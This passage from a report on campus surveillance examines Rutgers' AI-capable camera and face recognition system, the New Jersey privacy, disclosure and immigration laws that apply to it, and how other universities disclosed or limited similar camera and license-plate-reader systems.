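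Platkin requires an agency that receives a subpoena or court order for plate records to notify the county prosecutor, or the state's Division of Criminal Justice, before complying. The agency does not have to notify the driver. If the search leads to criminal charges, prosecutors must give the defendant the plate records, so a student facing charges would learn about the search, but one whom police looked up and then ruled out probably would not.

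### Requests from immigration officers

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) could seek campus data with a court order, under a sharing agreement, or by asking an officer who already has access. The ACLU of New Jersey reports that local police elsewhere have run searches for ICE as a "favor", even where ICE had no contract with the plate reader company.

In March 2026, Governor Sherrill signed two laws that restrict such help. The first generally bars New Jersey police from giving ICE nonpublic personal information for civil immigration enforcement (deportation rather than criminal prosecution). Shore News Network's *From ICE Raids to Benefits* lists exceptions for judicial warrants, court orders and some serious criminal cases. ICE commonly uses administrative warrants, which come from immigration officials rather than a judge.

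The law most likely covers Rutgers' officers, who already follow the attorney general's rules on plate data. It is less clear whether it covers the civilian staff who run the cameras. A bill introduced in October would repeal a key section of the law and leave police free to cooperate with ICE, according to Janoski (2026) in *Republican seeks to undo NJ police-ICE restrictions*.

The second law, the Privacy Protection Act (New Jersey Legislature, 2026), deals with plate records directly. It defines a plate recognition system as a searchable database built from cameras and software that reads plates. That definition would fit both Avigilon's plate reading and a roadside police reader. A Senate amendment, described in *Statement to Senate, No. 3522* (New Jersey Legislature, 2026), lets government bodies share plate data with police from other jurisdictions for criminal investigations if those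 police certify that they will follow certain terms.

In its summary of the law, Flock Safety tells customers that nobody may use the data for civil immigration enforcement. The policy group NJPP objects that police can still share plate data with federal agencies. Both can be right, since a federal agency could receive records for a criminal case and promise not to use them for deportations. The protection then depends on whether the agency keeps its promise and whether anyone checks.

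Cases in other states give some reason to worry. CT Insider found that outside agencies had searched Connecticut plate data thousands of times for reasons such as "ICE" and "immigration". Connecticut police had shared their data with a national network but had not run these searches themselves, according to Napack in *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*. In Illinois, a state audit found that U.S. Customs and Border Protection had searched plate data in apparent violation of state law. Flock's chief executive admitted that the company had not set up separate permissions for federal users, according to the Franklin Reporter & Advocate.

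Towns near Rutgers also share plate data widely. The same editorial cites reports that Franklin's data goes to 54 outside agencies and Edison's to 88, including police in Texas and California. Each added agency makes it harder for New Jersey officials to know why someone ran a search.

A separate executive order requires immigration officers to have a judicial warrant to enter nonpublic parts of state property for civil enforcement. In September, a federal judge dismissed the Trump administration's challenge to the order because the federal government cannot commandeer state resources, according to Law360's *Feds Can't Force NJ To Assist ICE Efforts, Judge Says*. The order applies to executive-branch departments and agencies, and it is unclear whether that includes a state university with its own governing board. Even if it does, the order would keep officers without a warrant out of a camera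 control room but would not settle who may receive a copy of the video.

### Identifying protesters

More than 50 police agencies ran searches connected with protest activity on Flock's national network of plate readers, according to an analysis of ten months of searches reported by the ACLU of New Jersey. Some of these searches were aimed at lawful activism, the analysis found. Others may have concerned real crimes.

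Campus video would be more useful than license plate readers for tracing people from a demonstration, because most students walk there and an operator could use appearance search. There is no public evidence that Rutgers has done this.

Attorney General Platkin's rules on plate records partly protect protesters. Police cannot use a peaceful protest to justify a crime-scene query, because it is not a crime. But the rules allow police to put a car on a hot list if they reasonably believe it was involved in a disorderly persons offense, New Jersey's term for a minor crime. If police treated a sit-in as such an offense, they could look for a participant's car.

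Rutgers' video policy lets investigators use recordings of incidents and has no special rule for protests. A dean investigating a breach of campus rules might treat a noisy but lawful demonstration as an incident. Rutgers could guard against this by requiring a suspected crime and a supervisor's written approval before anyone searches footage of a protest.

### Misuse by people with passwords

People with valid accounts can misuse license plate readers without hacking them. The ACLU of New Jersey cites a Georgia police chief who tracked an ex-girlfriend and her daughter about 600 times, and a Texas sheriff's nationwide search for a woman who had an abortion. After cases of officers tracking partners and relatives, Flock announced that it would require a case code for each search and automatically suspend users whose activity looked abnormal.

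New Jersey's audits have found much less. In 2023, agencies reported two significant violations. Both involved officers who used shared or borrowed accounts, but Polhemus reports that the searches themselves were justified. The two violations in 2024 involved users who had not completed their training, according to Edwards.

That record is encouraging, but the first audit could easily have missed a careful offender. Agencies had to check a random sample of at least 1 percent of their activity. If 10 of New Brunswick's 903 searches had been improper and an auditor had checked 10 at random, the auditor would have had only about an 11 percent chance of picking an improper one, and might still have accepted a false reason for it. The state expanded the samples for 2024 and had the State Police independently test whether searches were valid.

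Shared accounts are a particular problem. If three Rutgers employees used one password, an auditor could see from the log that somebody had followed a student across campus on video, but not which employee. The attorney general's rules require agencies to record the name of each user who searches plate data. Rutgers would have to write and enforce a similar rule for its video.

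## Notice, consent and the law in New Jersey

Rutgers does not appear to have broken any rule by staying silent about the Avigilon software. Its camera policy does not require notice, New Jersey's data privacy act probably exempts the university, and the state has no law on how public bodies may use face recognition. Criminal defendants can find out how police used face recognition to identify them, but a student who merely walked past a camera has no such right.

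### Rutgers' camera policy

The published text of the security technologies policy dates from February 10, 2020. Rutgers University tells readers to check its online policy library for the latest version, so it may have revised the text since. The policy is meant for "all members of the University community", but it doesn't mention biometrics, which are measurements of a person's body or behavior, such as a fingerprint or a face embedding. It also doesn't require the university to announce new equipment or software.

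Departments must consult the public safety division and its Identity and Access Management office before they buy or install cameras. This leaves every approval to the people who run the cameras. They could have approved the face recognition test themselves without telling any students or faculty.

Under the policy, employees can face discipline, and possibly civil or criminal liability, for "unauthorized use" of video. The policy doesn't list the authorized uses, so this rule mainly restrains individuals acting on their own. An employee who searched the cameras for a former partner would presumably be violating it, but an office that approved a month of face recognition might not be. The policy allows the public safety division to audit any department's cameras but doesn't provide for anyone to audit the division. It also mentions "associated procedures", which could contain stricter rules.

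A student arguing that Rutgers broke its own policy would have to rely on the commitment to preserve "reasonable expectations of privacy". The student could say that people who see a camera expect to be filmed but don't expect software to measure their faces. Rutgers could answer that courts use the same phrase and usually find little expectation of privacy in public places. The policy does not settle the disagreement or specify where students can take a complaint.

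### The state privacy act

New Jersey's data privacy act, which took effect on January 15, 2025, defines biometric data in a way that closely fits face recognition. The New Jersey Legislature's *NJ S332* (2022), the bill that became the act, lists "facial geometry" and "facial templates" as examples. The definition excludes ordinary photographs and videos but includes data computed from them to identify a specific individual.

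Under that definition, the embedding of Ana's photograph on a watch list would be biometric data. The embedding of a stranger, which the software computes only to check whether the stranger is Ana, is harder to classify. Appearance search is harder still, because an operator may follow someone in a red jacket across campus without learning who they are.

The act also defines consent strictly, as a clear affirmative act that shows freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous agreement. Accepting broad terms of use that mix data processing with unrelated information does not count. Signing a housing contract with a line about security technology would therefore not be consent under the act.

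However, these definitions probably don't bind Rutgers. In *N.J. Stat. § 56:8-166.13* (2023), the Legislature exempted "any State agency", using the definition in the state's conflicts of interest law. That definition, as published by the State of New Jersey, covers the executive departments and bodies within them, the Legislature, and "any independent State authority, commission, instrumentality or agency". Rutgers, a state university with its own governing board, seems to fit best in the last group.

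State officials already apply the conflicts law to Rutgers, and the New Jersey State Ethics Commission's *2025 Rutgers Compliance Review* (2025) found the university in substantial compliance. But the state's Supreme Court has hesitated to treat everyone at Rutgers as part of the state. In *In Re Determination of Executive Commission on Ethical Standards*, O'Hern considered whether a Rutgers law professor who ran a legal clinic was a "State employee" under the same law. The clinic wanted to appear before a state agency, as a private law school's clinic could, and the court did not believe the Legislature had meant to prevent this. The case concerned one professor's teaching, so it only modestly supports the idea that the whole university falls outside the exemption.

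The ALI Adviser's *New Jersey Enacts Comprehensive Privacy Law* notes that the act has no specific exemption for colleges and universities. A private university in New Jersey that handles enough people's data could therefore have duties that Rutgers lacks. The act would still not protect that university's staff at work, because its definition of a consumer excludes anyone acting "in a commercial or employment context."

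The exemption may not protect Rutgers' suppliers. The act applies to whoever decides why and how to process personal data. A vendor that used campus video for its own purposes, such as training its software, could fall under the act even though its customer did not. There is no public evidence that Avigilon has done this with Rutgers' video.

### Police use of face recognition

New Jersey's attorney general has detailed rules for license plate readers, but the state has almost none for face recognition. A Rutgers officer generally needs a documented reason to look up where a car has been, but state law sets no similar condition for using face recognition to look up where a person has been.

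The main exception is Attorney General Gurbir Grewal's 2020 ban on police use of Clearview AI, a face search app. The ban does not affect Avigilon's software. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Top court orders disclosures in N.J. cops’ use of facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that the attorney general's office later asked for public comments as a first step toward a statewide policy, but that the state still had no policy more than four years after that request. Little is known about how many of the state's 500 or so police agencies use face recognition, or how they use it.

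The New Jersey State Bar Foundation (2026) says that scanning people without their knowledge or permission creates privacy issues. Many people at Rutgers would agree, but New Jersey does not yet have a rule on such scanning that a student could enforce against the university.

### What prosecutors must disclose

Criminal defendants have the strongest right to information about face recognition. Police charged Francisco Arteaga with an armed robbery after a face recognition search. In *State v. Arteaga*, Mawla (2023), writing for a state appeals court, ordered prosecutors to give the defense 13 items, including the software's name, version and source code, its error rates, the photograph police had searched with, the list of possible matches, and the analyst's qualifications.

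The New York Police Department had run the search. EPIC's *NJ Court Says Defendant Entitled to Detailed Discovery* (2023), a summary by a privacy group that supported Arteaga in the case, notes that the defendant could get the information even though the agency was in another state. The same reasoning should apply if Rutgers gave ordinary video to an outside police force that ran the face recognition itself.

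The New Jersey Supreme Court replaced the 13-item list with a more flexible test on June 24, 2026. In *State v. Tybear Miles*, Fasciale (2026) wrote for a unanimous court that what a defendant can get depends on the facts of the case. Police were investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City in June 2021. An informant who had not seen the shooting watched video from nearby, recognized a man nicknamed "Fat Daddy" and gave police his Instagram username. Police ran the profile picture through a face recognition system. One search returned ten possible matches, with Miles eighth. Another returned ten, with pictures of Miles in the first five places.

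Prosecutors argued that they didn't plan to use the searches at trial and would have found Miles anyway. The court still ordered them to identify the software, its version and published error rates, the database and the operator. They also have to disclose the original picture, any edited copies and the pictures the software matched to it. Fasciale wrote that this basic information will usually be the minimum for a fair trial. The information could help Miles question how police investigated the case, or argue that one of the other possible matches was the killer.

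Miles did not get the source code. If prosecutors show a good reason to keep such information secret, a defendant has to show a "particularized need" for it. Arteaga had done so with a detailed statement from an expert, while Miles' lawyer told the court that the source code might not be relevant.

A ruling like this can fail if nobody kept the records. The State Police told prosecutors that they had no record of a request in Miles' case. The system belonged to a drug task force of federal, state and local agencies. Dillon Reisman of the ACLU of New Jersey, who argued in the case, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was still unclear which agency was responsible for the system.

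If Rutgers police used Avigilon's software to identify a suspect, they would need to save the version number, the settings, the picture and the list of matches. They might need to keep these records for years, since Miles was still seeking such information five years after the shooting. Control Center 6, an older Avigilon product, can delete its log after 90 days.

*New Jersey Supreme Court orders disclosure of police facial recognition use* (Knapp, 2026) explains that the court's decision applies even if prosecutors don't intend to present face recognition evidence at trial. But it helps only defendants, not people whom the software wrongly matched and police then ruled out. A student in a university disciplinary hearing could not rely on the decision directly, because it governs what prosecutors must disclose to defendants.

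The court also did not discuss appearance search. If police had followed a defendant across campus by the color of a jacket, the defendant would have a good argument for similar disclosure, because the court based its decision on whether the information was relevant to the defense. As in Miles' case, the software might have ranked several other people above the defendant.

### The Fourth Amendment in public places

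The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution bars unreasonable searches by the government. It applies to Rutgers as a state university but does not require the university to announce its cameras. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), courts have asked whether a person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The Supreme Court said in *Katz* that the amendment does not protect what people knowingly expose to the public. Filming Dev, the student in the earlier example, walking out of a library is therefore almost certainly not a search in the legal sense.

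Reconstructing a month of Dev's movements would be a harder case. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week of a suspect's cellphone location records, because they can reveal so much about a person's life. The court said it was not questioning the use of conventional tools such as security cameras, but Dev could argue that thousands of cameras, all searchable by appearance, are no longer a conventional tool.

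A federal appeals court accepted a similar argument in *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021) and ruled against a program of surveillance planes that let police trace people's movements across most of Baltimore. The decision does not bind courts in New Jersey, and Rutgers' cameras leave much larger gaps than the planes did. Dev might do better under the New Jersey Constitution. In *State v. Earls* (2013), the state's Supreme Court required a warrant for cellphone location data five years before the U.S. Supreme Court did.

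Announcing the software could weaken Dev's case, since it is harder to expect privacy from a system that the university has publicly described. But in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court suggested that the government could not end the privacy of the home simply by announcing on television that it would enter houses without warrants.

### Campus video and student records

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), the federal student records law, restricts what universities may disclose about students. It does not stop them from filming students or require them to announce cameras or software.

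FERPA covers a recording only if the university maintains it and it relates directly to a student. According to guidance from the U.S. Department of Education, a video of a fight generally relates directly to the students whom the school disciplines over it, but not to people who were just walking by. FERPA therefore does not cover most of what campus cameras record.

FERPA also doesn't cover recordings that a campus law enforcement unit makes and keeps for law enforcement. The definition of such a unit includes offices that maintain a campus's physical security, so Rutgers could argue that it covers Identity and Access Management as well as the police. If a dean obtains a copy for a disciplinary case, though, that copy can become a student record, and the student can ask to see it. Bergen stressed that some Rutgers students are only 17. Even they exercise these rights themselves, because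 FERPA transfers the rights from parents to students when they enter college.

A university that built a face recognition watch list from student ID photos would not clearly violate FERPA, even if the list included every student. FERPA's regulations define biometric records to include facial characteristics, and they treat those records as information that can identify a student. But university officials may see student records without consent if they have a legitimate educational interest, and a university may classify photographs as "directory information", which it can release more freely. There is no public evidence that Rutgers made such a list.

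### Bills in the Legislature

Lawmakers in New Jersey are considering three bills on related subjects. None of them would require Rutgers to tell students about its software.

| Bill | What it would require | Would it reach Rutgers? | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1323 | School districts tell parents their rules on AI surveillance and post signs | No | Passed the Assembly, and in the Senate Education Committee by mid-March 2026 |
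| A-759 | The attorney general studies police face recognition and recommends a statewide policy | Its police, through the study and any policy that follows | Assembly committee hearing in October 2026 |
| A-3076 | The attorney general does the same for police AI, with a rule that officers check AI-written reports | Its police, in the same way | Assembly committee hearing in October 2026 |

A1323 comes closest to requiring the notice that Rutgers students say they didn't get. It applies to any system with AI capabilities, including cameras, X-ray machines and body scanners, and the Assembly passed it almost unanimously, New Jersey 101.5 reported. Assemblyman Cody Miller, a Democrat, told the station that the cameras raise questions about whether they capture face data, whether they track patterns in students' behavior, and who gets the information. If the bill became law, high schools in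 Newark would have to post signs about AI surveillance, but Rutgers' Newark campus would not. Lawmakers could extend the bill to public universities, but they would need to require notice to students instead of parents.

The two police bills are at an earlier stage. *NJ lawmakers want safeguards for police use of AI, facial recognition software* (Janoski, 2026) reports that the sponsors want to know how police use the technology before deciding on restrictions. At the October hearing, Joe Danielson, the Democrat who chairs the committee, said that "proactive communications" were critical to public trust. The attorney general's study under A-759 would cover how accurate the available software is and how police use it.

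If the attorney general later made the recommendations binding, as happened with plate readers, the Rutgers police would have to follow them, but civilian staff who run the cameras might not have to. There is also reason to doubt that another study would produce rules quickly, since the effort to write a statewide policy is unfinished.

### Bergen's demands and the state grant

In a letter that anntomokorosen reprinted, Assemblyman Brian Bergen asked the state to withhold all of Rutgers' $500,000 grant until the university discloses everything the system can do and turns off face recognition. University leaders would also have to testify under oath in Trenton, the state capital, about what they bought, what data they keep, who receives it and why nobody told students.

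Rutgers won the grant for its social media center in a competition, according to Chalkbeat's *How does social media affect New Jersey teens?* (2026). A psychologist, a communication scholar and an addiction specialist will lead the research, and more than two dozen teams of high school students in 10 counties are already answering questions about their social media use. Governor Mikie Sherrill said she wanted "insights that everyone can trust".

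Bergen calls it hypocritical to give Rutgers that money while it conceals surveillance of its own students. Federal rules on research with human subjects generally require informed consent, so the center's researchers would normally have to ask teenagers and their parents before collecting data. But those rules usually don't apply to equipment tests, so the camera office did not have to ask anyone before testing face recognition.

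However, withholding the grant would mostly punish people who had nothing to do with the cameras, including the researchers and the teenagers they hope to help. It might also give the state little leverage over the public safety division. The grant is only a third of what Rutgers reportedly spent on the system, and there is no sign that the division would receive any of it.

Rutgers could meet all of Bergen's conditions and still run appearance search on every connected camera. The letter asks for one full disclosure, but not for a rule requiring the university to announce later changes. If a software update added a new function, students would again depend on a reporter to find it.

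Neither Rutgers nor Sherrill appears to have answered these demands publicly. The governor announced the grant before Bergen wrote the letter, and by Bergen's account the announcement did not mention the cameras, though the newsletter calls it a "response" to the surveillance. The state also does not appear to have delayed the grant or called a hearing. Bergen belongs to the minority party in the Assembly and cannot do either alone.

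### Arguments for keeping quiet

Security officials have a good reason to withhold a map of the cameras, because someone who knows which stairwell has no camera can use it to avoid being recorded. That reason doesn't justify withholding a list of what the software does.

Keeping the software's functions secret may have some value too. A thief who knows that operators search by clothing can change jackets between buildings. But Avigilon advertises these functions, and a news article can reveal that a university has them. A careful thief might cover up anyway to avoid ordinary cameras.

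Rutgers lists deterring crime as the first purpose of its cameras. Appearance search software can't deter people who have never heard of it, so if officials believe it discourages theft, they have a reason to give notice of it.

San Diego State defended its Avigilon cameras as a routine upgrade and told 10News that it had demanded corrections to coverage suggesting that it used the software to track people. Its defense is also an argument against special notice. On this view, announcing every function that comes with a new product would alarm people about uses that will never happen.

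That is a fair objection to publishing a vendor's whole brochure, but a weaker reason to say nothing about functions that are running. A university could address most of the alarm by stating in advance which functions are on and which are off. Rutgers would have more trouble making this objection than San Diego State, because Rutgers reportedly tested face recognition.

### Whether students could consent

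Asking students to sign a consent form would not resolve Chris Sergio's complaint about an unsigned social contract. Consent under the state privacy act has to be freely given, and students who live in a dormitory cannot avoid the cameras at its front door. A student who refused consent would have to find other housing and would still pass cameras on the way to class.

Real consent is possible for narrower uses. Volunteers can agree to a test in a closed corridor, and residents could choose to open a door with their face or a card. For cameras that cover everyone, a university can realistically offer notice and a chance to object.

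That chance matters most before the system is running. The University at Buffalo's plan for a spring trial of plate-reading cameras was public by October, as Buckley reported, and officials were already responding to students' privacy concerns. The officials may go ahead with the trial anyway, but students can still ask for changes before it begins. At Rutgers, students learned about the face recognition test after it had happened.

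An expert at Rutgers had already given similar advice to towns. In *Public Policy and Surveillance Tech*, an article that the university's public policy school posted on its website, Pfeiffer (2025) advised them to list their surveillance technologies and record what data they collect and who controls access. Pfeiffer suggested that a public discussion might be worthwhile before adopting new technology, and that officials should consider whether it is "obvious or invisible to those affected by it." Pfeiffer added that clear policies can "lower the temperature" when questions come up. The advice was for municipalities, but a campus with its own police force and tens of thousands of residents and workers has much in common with a town.

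The ACLU of New Jersey's *Artificial Intelligence Threatens Our Civil Rights* (2026) makes the broader argument that in a democracy people have a say in how their rights are protected. People need notice to have that say, because they can't object to a system, request its records or ask a legislator to restrict it if they have never heard of it. Notice alone isn't enough, since a university can announce a system and ignore every objection.

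### Telling people about the software

Signs like the ones Rutgers planned in 2006 are enough for equipment that only records, but software needs a different sort of notice.

Two other universities have put such information in writing. Brown University states that its cameras do not record audio or use face recognition, but warns that a government agency that lawfully obtains a recording might analyze it with such tools. Princeton Alumni Weekly's *University to Install Cameras Following Security Concerns* reports that Princeton told its campus in a memo that new cameras would not use face recognition and would automatically blur faces for all viewers except authorized investigators.

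Rutgers could publish a similar notice. It would need to say whether operators can search for people by appearance, whether face recognition and plate reading are on, how long the university keeps the resulting data, and who outside the university can get it. To prevent another surprise, Rutgers would also have to commit to updating the notice before turning on or testing anything new.

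## How other universities disclosed or limited their systems

Students at San Diego State University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) learned from student newspapers what their campus cameras could do. Princeton, Brown and the University at Buffalo announced their plans themselves. All five universities deny using face recognition on this equipment, but an outsider would struggle to confirm that. Promises about visible things, such as camera locations, are much easier to check.

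| University | Who first described the system | What the equipment can do | What the university says it uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego State | Student newspaper, 2024 | Recognize faces, read plates, search by appearance, flag unusual behavior | Alerts about faulty cameras and, in some statements, about motion |
| MIT | Student newspaper, April 2026 | Detect faces, crowds and loitering, and estimate age and gender | No AI analysis of campus activity |
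| Buffalo | The university, August 2026 | Read plates and record what vehicles look like | Nothing yet, because the trial is on hold |
| Princeton | The university, March 2023 | Record video and blur faces | Both functions |
| Brown | The university, 2026 | Record video without sound | Recording, without face recognition |

### How people found out

Two student government bodies at San Diego State had heard presentations about the university's Avigilon project before The Daily Aztec described it in 2024, according to spokesperson Cory Marshall. Neither body appears to have voted on it.

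In 2026, students in an investigative journalism class analyzed a list of camera locations that California's state university system had released. In an article that Times of San Diego reprinted, they counted more than 330 cameras in residence halls, including 79 in Huaxyacac, the largest hall for first-year students. Campus police replied that the list was not the latest version. Rutgers could probably withhold a similar list under New Jersey law.

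San Diego State's handbook for housing residents says there are cameras in lobbies, lounges, laundry rooms and hallways, but it doesn't mention the AI software. The housing license agreement doesn't mention the cameras either.

The Tech published its investigation about five months after MIT started installing cameras. MIT is private and does not have to answer public records requests, so the newspaper relied on contractors' documents it had obtained. In one, the German company Siemens proposed 521 cameras for academic buildings at a cost of nearly $2 million. Other plans covered 67 outdoor cameras, some near dormitories.

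Princeton told students, staff and faculty about its cameras in a memo on March 8, 2023, the month it started adding them at dormitory entrances. It had held a feedback session the previous November, before a university committee approved the cameras. About 36 percent of the 220 students who filled out a feedback form did not want cameras on campus, Princeton Alumni Weekly reported. People with strong views are more likely to fill out such a form, so the figure may not represent the student body.

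Brown announced its dormitory cameras before it had published rules for them. In *Camera expansion*, a letter dated June 3, 2026, officials said work on the residence halls would start that summer and a public policy was still being finalized. Until then, the public safety department had followed an internal policy. Brown had 1,340 cameras at the time and now has almost 2,000, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Brown University adds 700 cameras in wake of deadly shooting*.

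The University at Buffalo gave its campus the most warning. On August 26, 2026, it announced in *UB evaluating use of license plate readers* that it was considering a trial, before it had chosen locations or a start date. However, the normal approval process would not have caught privacy problems. An anonymous facilities employee told the student newspaper, The Spectrum, that colleagues had worried about the plan all summer, but that the department could only review whether the installation met building codes (*University Police looks to start trial of Flock cameras*).

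### What the equipment can do and what the universities use

San Diego State's police have described their use of AI in different ways. In 2024 they told The Daily Aztec that they would limit it to "technical diagnostics" and "anomaly detection", including alerts about motion in restricted areas. In 2026 their spokesperson, Amanda Stills, again mentioned motion alerts outside business hours. But she later wrote to 10News that the software only reported blocked or broken cameras, and that any inference of use "beyond that" was "wholly inaccurate".

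The statements agree on the most important point, that the police say they do not use the system to track people. The disagreement over motion alerts may only mean that Stills simplified the last statement, but a student who read all three could not tell whether the police had turned the alerts off or just not mentioned them.

Avigilon's proposal suggests that the university once wanted more. Its list of "desired capabilities" included license plate readers, gunshot detectors and AI searches for physical characteristics, as well as the detection of unusual behavior. The journalism students concluded that the university's intent "went far beyond maintenance and efficiency". The list is good evidence that the university and its vendor discussed these functions, but weaker evidence of how the police use the cameras now.

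San Diego State University's police demanded "urgent corrections" to coverage suggesting that they tracked people with the system. The Daily Aztec's 2024 story includes a correction about when the upgrades happened and an added police statement about how the department intended to use them. Neither changes the newspaper's account of what the system can do. Peter Herman, a professor at the university, thought privacy fears were "overblown" but said the university could have explained the upgrade better, according to The College Fix's *SDSU police dispute privacy concerns over 1,300 AI-equipped campus cameras*.

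MIT has gone further than San Diego State by denying that its cameras have face recognition. According to MIT's *Campus Security Cameras*, the program also does not use AI "in any way" to observe or analyze campus activity. Glen Shor, MIT's executive vice president and treasurer, told the faculty the same thing at meetings on May 13 and October 21, 2026.

The Tech reported that the cameras can detect faces, face masks, crowds and loitering, and can sort people by age, gender and clothing color. Shor's statement about face recognition can still be true, because detecting a face is different from recognizing it. A camera can draw a box around a face and label it as a young woman's without comparing her with anyone on a watch list. Shor's statement about AI can also be true if MIT has left the other functions off.

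The Tech reported that an AI product called Ai-RGUS would continually monitor nearly all the cameras. If Ai-RGUS only checks whether they are working, MIT can fairly say that it does not use AI to analyze campus activity. But its statement that the program will continue with "no AI" would still be too broad.

A university's statement that its cameras don't have face recognition also doesn't rule out its use on servers, which can run it on ordinary video. Brown's warning that a government agency might analyze its recordings rests on the same fact.

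### Which limits are in writing

San Diego State must follow California State University's *Systemwide Video Security Camera Policy* (2020). Under that policy, security cameras may not capture audio, and campuses should erase recordings after 30 days unless they have a compelling reason or a request from certain officials to keep them. Campus police must also log each request to view footage, including the requester's name, the reason and the approver's name. Rutgers' published policy does not require such a log.

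The California policy exempts campus police officers carrying out their normal duties, and the police run the cameras. Its limits therefore apply mostly to other officials who ask to see footage. The policy predates the AI upgrade and doesn't mention face recognition. The police confirmed to The Daily Aztec in 2024 that they had not written a new policy for the AI features.

The policy requires notices about cameras at all campus entrances. Stills told the student reporters that San Diego State had no signs "specific to camera locations" and that adding them would jeopardize public safety. That statement can be consistent with the policy, since a sign at a campus entrance does not reveal where any camera is.

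Brown University's *Security Camera Oversight and Recording Retention Policy* bars cameras from dormitory lounges and from residential hallways away from an entrance, where San Diego State allows them. Brown normally keeps recordings for 30 days. The public safety department can hide a camera only with written authorization for each incident and approval from a senior administrator outside the department. Any vendor that stores the video must sign a contract with data protection terms, which would partly address the Rutgers computer science student's worries about outside servers.

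Brown says its cameras do not use face recognition, but its policy has no similar statement about appearance search. Princeton's and MIT's denials of face recognition leave the same gap, although MIT's broader denial of AI analysis would cover appearance search.

Princeton's automatic face blurring is unusual because it uses video analytics to protect privacy. The software has to find each face before blurring it, and the system has to keep the original faces in some form because authorized investigators can see them. Princeton generally keeps footage for up to 90 days, three times as long as Brown. Staff do not normally watch it live, but they may do so for several reasons, including "event monitoring", which could include watching a protest.

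Universities also differ on whether they may use video to discipline students. MIT's technology department forbids it. But The Tech found from police radio recordings that MIT's police had repeatedly used video to identify people suspected of infractions, including members of the university. That would not break the rule if the cases stayed with the police, but the rule would offer little protection if officers passed the names to a dean. California State University explicitly reserves the right to use video in student discipline, and Brown lets officials conducting university investigations request video.

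University at Buffalo's *License Plate Readers* describes proposed limits on the university's Flock system. The system would delete plate data after seven days unless the police needed it for an investigation. Only certain campus investigators could search the data, and the university would opt out of Flock's national database. Local police could get data for relevant investigations, with permission. University at Albany's *License Plate Readers for Public Safety* gives a longer retention period of 30 days at that sister campus, but is more specific about oversight. The police chief there reviews monthly audits.

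These limits would apply to the new Flock readers. Buffalo's parking office has had plate readers on its vehicles since fall 2023, and the university's description of the trial does not give a deletion period for their data. A student reading it could easily think the university deletes all its plate data after a week.

### What changed after people objected

The University at Buffalo made the clearest concession, announcing on November 5, 2026, that it had "indefinitely paused" its license plate reader (LPR) trial to gather input (University at Buffalo, 2026). President Caroline Attardo Genco wanted "additional conversation and engagement with the university community" before deciding, according to WKBW's *University at Buffalo indefinitely pauses plans to use LPR technology*.

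A committee of students, faculty and staff will collect opinions and draft a framework for using the readers and handling the data. Senior leaders will then decide whether to go ahead, so the committee can't stop the trial by itself. The pause doesn't affect other agencies' readers nearby. The Spectrum found that the police in Amherst, the town around the North Campus, have one at a roundabout, and the transit authority has one near the South Campus.

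Buffalo probably found it easier to pause its plans because it had not installed anything and had little money at stake. Flock had offered the 60-day trial for free, according to BTPM's *UB pausing plans for Flock cameras to gather campus input*. Free trials are easier to back out of, but they can also be harder to discover. Rutgers' $49,000 demonstration left a purchase record for NJ.com to find, whereas a free one might have left only an agreement or some emails.

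At MIT, objections stopped a possible expansion into AI but did not lead to the removal of any cameras. Over the summer, the administration set up a group of faculty, staff, students and postdoctoral researchers to advise on whether to use AI with the cameras. *The MIT Professors Bedazzling Security Cameras to Highlight Campus Surveillance* (Lee, 2026) describes how five tenured professors began decorating the cameras with rhinestones, tinsel and googly eyes in August. They had held seven decorating sessions by October 20. The police usually took the decorations down afterward, although the lenses were not blocked.

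The protest was partly an unofficial notice, since the googly eyes drew attention to small ceiling cameras that are easy to miss. The professors borrowed the idea from Jill Magid, an artist and MIT graduate who put rhinestones on cameras at Amsterdam's police headquarters in 2002.

The professors also distrusted the advisory group. Lee reports that many eligible faculty members could not join it, and Catherine D'Ignazio, one of the protesters, said administrators already knew what the critics would say. The critics still got much of what they wanted, because MIT stopped exploring the use of AI with the cameras and said it had "no plans to revisit the issue."

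MIT attributed this decision to the advisory group, conversations with other community members and growing concern about the pace of AI development. The protest may also have contributed, but how much is unclear from the order of events. MIT still owns cameras with these functions, and having "no plans" to use them is weaker than a rule against using them.

San Diego State has not reported any new limits since the articles appeared, although Stills said the police did not plan to invest in more AI technology. The city of San Diego responded more forcefully to a similar dispute that did not involve AI. In 2016 it installed streetlight sensors to collect traffic and weather data without making clear to the public that they included cameras. In a clear example of function creep, investigators accessed the cameras at least 35 times during the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests to identify people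 they suspected of vandalism, looting and property destruction. After a backlash, the city council passed rules on surveillance technology, The Daily Aztec reported.

### What an outsider can check

Princeton said in a March 2023 memo that its new cameras would be at "exterior doorways", but two months later students found them inside Blair and Buyers halls, according to The Daily Princetonian's *Despite University memo, security cameras being mounted indoors* (2023). University spokesperson Michael Hotchkiss said the buildings' architecture prevented effective placement outside. He gave the newspaper a picture from one camera, which showed the door and some of the surrounding hallway.

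Princeton left the cameras in place and planned to change its published answers to match their positions. The explanation is plausible, and a camera just inside a door films most of the same people as one just outside. But the students noticed the change only because it was visible, and no resident could have known if Princeton had turned off its face blurring that week.

The table lists some of the safeguards and the evidence that could confirm them.

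| Safeguard | Where | How someone could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dormitory cameras only near entrances | Princeton, Brown | Walk through the building |
| Notices at campus entrances | San Diego State | Visit the entrances |
| No face recognition | All five | Inspect the software licenses and settings |
| Blurred faces for most viewers | Princeton | Watch an ordinary user open a recording |
| Deletion after 7 to 90 days | All five | Inspect the storage settings and any exported copies |
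| Limited access to footage | San Diego State, Brown | Compare the software's log with the approved requests |
| No sharing through Flock's national database | Buffalo, if the trial goes ahead | Inspect the sharing settings and search logs |

Only the first two checks are possible without the university's help. Purchase records can show a face recognition license, but not the system's current settings. Internal audits help only if the auditors are willing to find fault with their own department, and at Buffalo the campus police would audit their own searches.

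Universities can also withdraw written limits. According to the University of Michigan Faculty Senate's *Resolution concerning surveillance on campus*, the university withdrew its security camera policy around or after the time it installed at least 1,200 new cameras, and the replacement "markedly reduces the protections". That is the critics' judgment, but they could compare the two policies because both were in writing. A change in an unwritten practice, such as San Diego State's decision to leave its AI tracking features unused, is harder to notice.

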